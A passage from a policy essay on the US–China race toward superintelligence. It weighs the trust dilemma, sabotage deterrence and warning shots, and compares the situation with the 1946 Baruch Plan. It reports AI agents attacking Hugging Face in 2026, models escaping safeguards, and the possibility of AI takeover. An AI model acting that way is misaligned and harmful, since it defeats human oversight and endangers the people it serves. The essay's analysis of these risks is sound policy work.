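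The first is war, because superintelligence could be decisive only if it overcame a rival's nuclear weapons, and a nuclear-armed rival would therefore have reason to attack the project before it was finished. Good security would not help much, since a rival that could not keep up by stealing the system would have more reason to bomb the data centers. A state could avoid an attack if its rival did not understand what was at stake, but Katzke and Futerman think there would then be no reason to race. The rival might also not know how far the project had got, which they think is unlikely with projects so large. Or it might expect to win the race itself, but they think the race would then be so close that nobody had time for safety.

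The second danger is losing control of the AI. If AI improved gradually, rivals would have time to catch up or interfere, so a decisive lead would probably require a very sudden jump in capability. Such a jump would also leave researchers the least time to learn how to control the system.

Finally, a state might win the race and keep control of its AI. A few officials or executives would then command a system stronger than every army in the world, including their own country's. Americans who want to race in order to defend democracy against China might end up ruled by people who don't need votes to hold power.

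In the racing calculation, these arguments raise c2, reduce V and add the harm from a possible war. They are strong arguments against racing, but they don't show that a government should hold back while its rival races, because the rival could still win.

Katzke and Futerman therefore focus on what happens before anyone has started. They argue that superintelligence is a "trust dilemma", in which each side would rather hold back as long as the other does, and races only out of fear that the other will. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race, although both would prefer that neither did.

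Which of the two applies depends on how dangerous a single project would be. Suppose neither side gains or loses anything if neither races. With V at 10, K at 100 and c1 at 5 percent, a government that raced alone could expect to gain 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5, so it would be tempted to cheat, as in a prisoner's dilemma. If c1 is above about 9 percent (10/110), racing alone is worse than mutual restraint, so the temptation disappears. Much of the argument about whether restraint is possible depends on c1, which experts disagree about enormously.

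Even in a trust dilemma, the amount of trust required varies a great deal. In Katzke and Futerman's example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A side that races alone gets 2, and the other gets nothing. With these payoffs, a government should hold back if it sees more than a one in nine chance that the other will. But if c1 is 10 percent and c2 is 15 percent in the racing calculation, the government needs to be about 70 percent sure that the other will hold back. Washington or Beijing would find it hard to be that confident, particularly soon after somebody had tried to disable the world's data centers.

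Inspections could supply some of that confidence. *The Manhattan Trap* draws on research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because transparency conflicts with security. Inspectors must see enough to catch cheating, but a state that lets them see too much may expose itself to attack. Katzke and Futerman think this conflict would be mild for superintelligence, because satellites can already detect developers' enormous data centers. They acknowledge that inspection would become harder if developers could train one system across many small sites or with far fewer chips.

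Hendrycks and colleagues are much more skeptical of voluntary restraint. They point out that the abilities that would trigger a pause, such as hacking, are the ones that armed forces want. In their view, countries would sign a treaty that lacked reliable checks and then carry on in secret.

If Horowitz is right to doubt that whoever first builds very capable AI wins everything, the danger of a preventive war is smaller. But a government might still race for an ordinary military or economic advantage, as Stalin did. It would have less reason to stop, because the trap applies only to governments that believe in total victory.

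### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a research organization. His co-authors are Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then led the AI data company Scale AI. They think governments can avoid the worst kind of race without trusting each other, because each can sabotage the other's projects. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return.

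Sabotage could begin with spying on a company's messages and employees. A government could then covertly corrupt the training data or make chips fail more often than usual. If that did not work, it could openly attack the data centers or their power plants, first with cyberweapons and then with missiles, and eventually threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think missiles would probably be unnecessary. They also doubt that anyone could protect a large data center by putting it underground, since that would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and rivals could sabotage it during construction.

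On this view, a government that is convinced AI can be decisive has less reason to race, because its rivals would stop it before it won. If the threat of sabotage cut q from 40 to 10 percent in the first example, the government should race only if c2 were below about 7 percent. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to strengthen the standoff by telling each other what would provoke an attack, building data centers far from cities and allowing inspections. AI inspectors might one day check a rival's computers and report only whether the rival was following the rules.

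Katzke and Futerman similarly expect a state that falls behind to consider attacking. They count this among the main dangers of racing, whereas *Superintelligence Strategy* relies on the fear of such attacks to keep the peace.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence has a serious weakness. Nuclear powers threaten to retaliate after an obvious attack, but a government that wanted to stop an AI project would have to strike first, based on intelligence about how close the project was to success. The American analysts who believed in a missile gap were badly wrong, even though missiles are large objects and easier to detect than progress in AI. A government might start a war over an ordinary product if it overestimated a rival's AI, and would act too late if it underestimated it.

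History is not very encouraging either. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Stuxnet as an example of covert sabotage, but it slowed Iran's nuclear program only a little, and Iran then built up its own cyber forces. Governments have also sometimes let a rival obtain a terrible weapon rather than risk a war to prevent it. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s, but the United States did not attack, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

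A failed attempt to disable every competitor would be sabotage on a huge scale. If it nearly succeeded, it would prove that data centers are vulnerable, so officials considering a race would have to expect attacks on their own. Every data center owner would then try to repair its defenses, but Hendrycks and colleagues warn that even rumors of fortified data centers could make rivals suspect a bid for dominance. Repairs made after a near miss might therefore look like preparations for another attempt.

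Some strategists would rather not choose yet. *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026) summarizes a paper by RAND, an American research organization that advises the government. RAND recommends a strategy of "Freedom of Action", in which the United States spends money now to keep its options open, because so much about superintelligence is uncertain. It would develop technology for verifying possible agreements, adapt its security agencies to AI and prepare emergency plans. This seems sensible, though a rival that saw only the security spending might not be able to tell it from racing.

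### Warning shots

Many people concerned about AI have hoped for a third possibility, in which a frightening but limited accident persuades governments to impose restraint. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay named after the group of agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026, gives this as one reason its writer long thought catastrophe unlikely. The writer expected politicians and the public to "come down hard on the companies" once the danger became real.

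Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had argued against this hope four years earlier. In early 2021 he had advised people to treat the COVID-19 pandemic as practice for AI. *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (Soares, 2022) observed that the pandemic had killed millions of people and cost trillions of dollars, but governments had still not banned gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them. By his account, only a handful of researchers wanted that work to continue. AI has enormous commercial interests behind it, and the case for expecting a catastrophe from it is harder to explain. He saw little reason to expect governments to handle AI better when they had failed on an easier problem even after a disaster.

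Several readers thought Soares had generalized too much from one case. Governments acted strongly after the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001. They also worked to fix the Y2K computer bug, track asteroids and secure Soviet nuclear weapons after the Cold War, all without waiting for a disaster. One reader suggested that the response depends partly on whether leaders feel personally at risk, whether the harm is sudden and whether officials already have a plan. A defender of Soares answered that AI is harder than any of these problems, so governments would have to perform better than they ever have.

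The readers make the stronger case that governments can react, but a strong reaction may be the wrong one. After the September 11 attacks, the United States also invaded Iraq. A warning shot from AI might likewise convince officials mainly that it is powerful and that they should spend more on it.

It's also hard to get people to agree that a warning shot has happened. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* includes a comment quoting the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who called a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". By definition nothing terrible has happened yet, so a skeptic can describe the event as a minor bug that engineers have fixed.

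In 2026 Soares responded to the incidents as though they might change minds. He wrote a New York Times editorial telling readers who had not been worried about AI that they should be now. The newsletter *Against Moloch 38* recommends the editorial as a good explanation of the Hugging Face incident. In September he wrote in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* (Soares, 2026) that it had "gone mainstream" among AI researchers to believe a rush to superintelligence carries at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction.

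This is consistent with his earlier essay, since an advocate can expect a warning to fail and still try to use it. He had also expected less from governments than from companies, and so far he has been largely right. OpenAI's slowdown, which it announced on 18 August, came with an overhaul of its research and training systems, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). One of his readers had suggested in 2022 that a warning shot might make the leading laboratories slow down even if policy stayed the same.

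Legislators have reacted too, though some still want to win the race. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced an AI Kill Switch Act to deal with models that escape their safeguards, according to the newsletter *AI #179 Part 2*. It also quotes Senator Mark Warner, who said that America "does need to win the AI race", though not with "no guardrails at all". Warner's position could be popular because it lets a government respond to both the danger and the rival. It would probably reduce c1 and c2 somewhat, but more governments would join a race that looks safer.

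People who want firmer limits disagree about how long they can wait. *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that warning shots now look more likely than early writers on AI safety assumed, and that hardly anyone is planning what to do after one. Others fear there may not be another. In a passage quoted by *Alone again facing the possibility of AI takeover*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face incident, thought the incident was more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She was not sure there would be another warning shot "before it's too late". Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, concludes that governments should ban superintelligence now instead of waiting for a warning shot.

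A failed attempt at decisive action would alert governments to the danger of AI, but it would also be a hostile act. Governments can treat an accident as a common problem, and after the incidents of 2026 the United States and China at least agreed to talk. If one of them believed the other had approved the attempt, it would have much less reason to see the danger as shared.

### The Baruch Plan

Governments faced a similar choice in 1946, after Hiroshima had shown what an atomic bomb could do. In March the American government published a report, largely the work of Robert Oppenheimer, which proposed that an international authority take over all dangerous work on atomic energy. President Truman asked the financier Bernard Baruch to present a plan to the United Nations. Baruch kept the proposed authority but added punishments for violators, and insisted that no country could use its Security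 Council veto to escape them. Five days after he presented the plan on 14 June, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, offered a very different one.

| Question | American plan | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Who would control dangerous work? | An international authority, which would own or manage it from the uranium mines onward | National governments |
| What would happen to existing bombs? | The United States would give them up after the controls were working | Every state would destroy its bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect |
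| Who would check for cheating? | International inspectors | National governments, which would pass their own laws against it within six months |
| Who would punish it? | The United Nations, with no veto | The Security Council, with the veto |

Each side wanted the other to take the first risk. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to inspectors and stopped its bomb project while the United States still had bombs. Even after giving them up, the Americans would have known how to build more. Under the Soviet proposal, the United States would have destroyed its only bombs without any reliable way to know whether Stalin was making his own, which he was.

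Inspection was especially hard for the Soviet Union to accept. It was a closed country, badly damaged by the war, and foreign inspectors would have learned how weak it was and perhaps where to bomb it. Coe and Vaynman describe this conflict between transparency and security. Stalin also had little reason to trust a majority at the United Nations that usually voted with Washington.

Neither government stopped its program while the diplomats talked. The United States tested an atomic bomb at Bikini, in the Pacific, on 1 July, and Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act a month later. On 25 December the first Soviet reactor began working in Moscow. Five days later, the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote had no practical effect because the Soviet Union could block the plan in the Security Council.

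Some historians blame Baruch for making an already difficult proposal impossible by attacking the veto. Others think Stalin would have rejected any plan that left him without a bomb. The second view seems more likely, since Stalin's crash program was ten months old when Baruch presented his plan. It also fits Holloway's view. But a milder plan would have tested Stalin's intentions better.

Stalin had a great deal to lose if the Americans kept their nuclear monopoly, and building his own bomb carried almost no risk of losing control of it, since bombs do not act by themselves. Governments that fear losing control of AI have a reason for restraint that he lacked. They may also start from a more equal position, because the United States and China both have advanced AI. But after a near miss, one of them might have a far more advanced system than the other, and they would again have to decide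 who gave up what first.

Enforcement would be harder with AI in at least one way, because a government could hand over an AI system in front of inspectors and keep a copy on a few disks. Baruch's authority would have controlled uranium mines and large factories, and uranium can't be copied. With AI, inspectors would have to watch the chips needed to run the system, which is possible only while those chips are scarce and run in large data centers. Hendrycks and colleagues mention a proposal for an international AI project that resembles the Baruch Plan, but say it has attracted less interest from policymakers than an American project would.

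The United States and the Soviet Union eventually reached agreements, after both had built large arsenals. In October 1962 the Cuban Missile Crisis brought them close to nuclear war. In June 1963 they agreed to set up a direct communications link between Washington and Moscow, and in August they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Both sides kept testing underground, and the Soviet arsenal kept growing until the 1980s.
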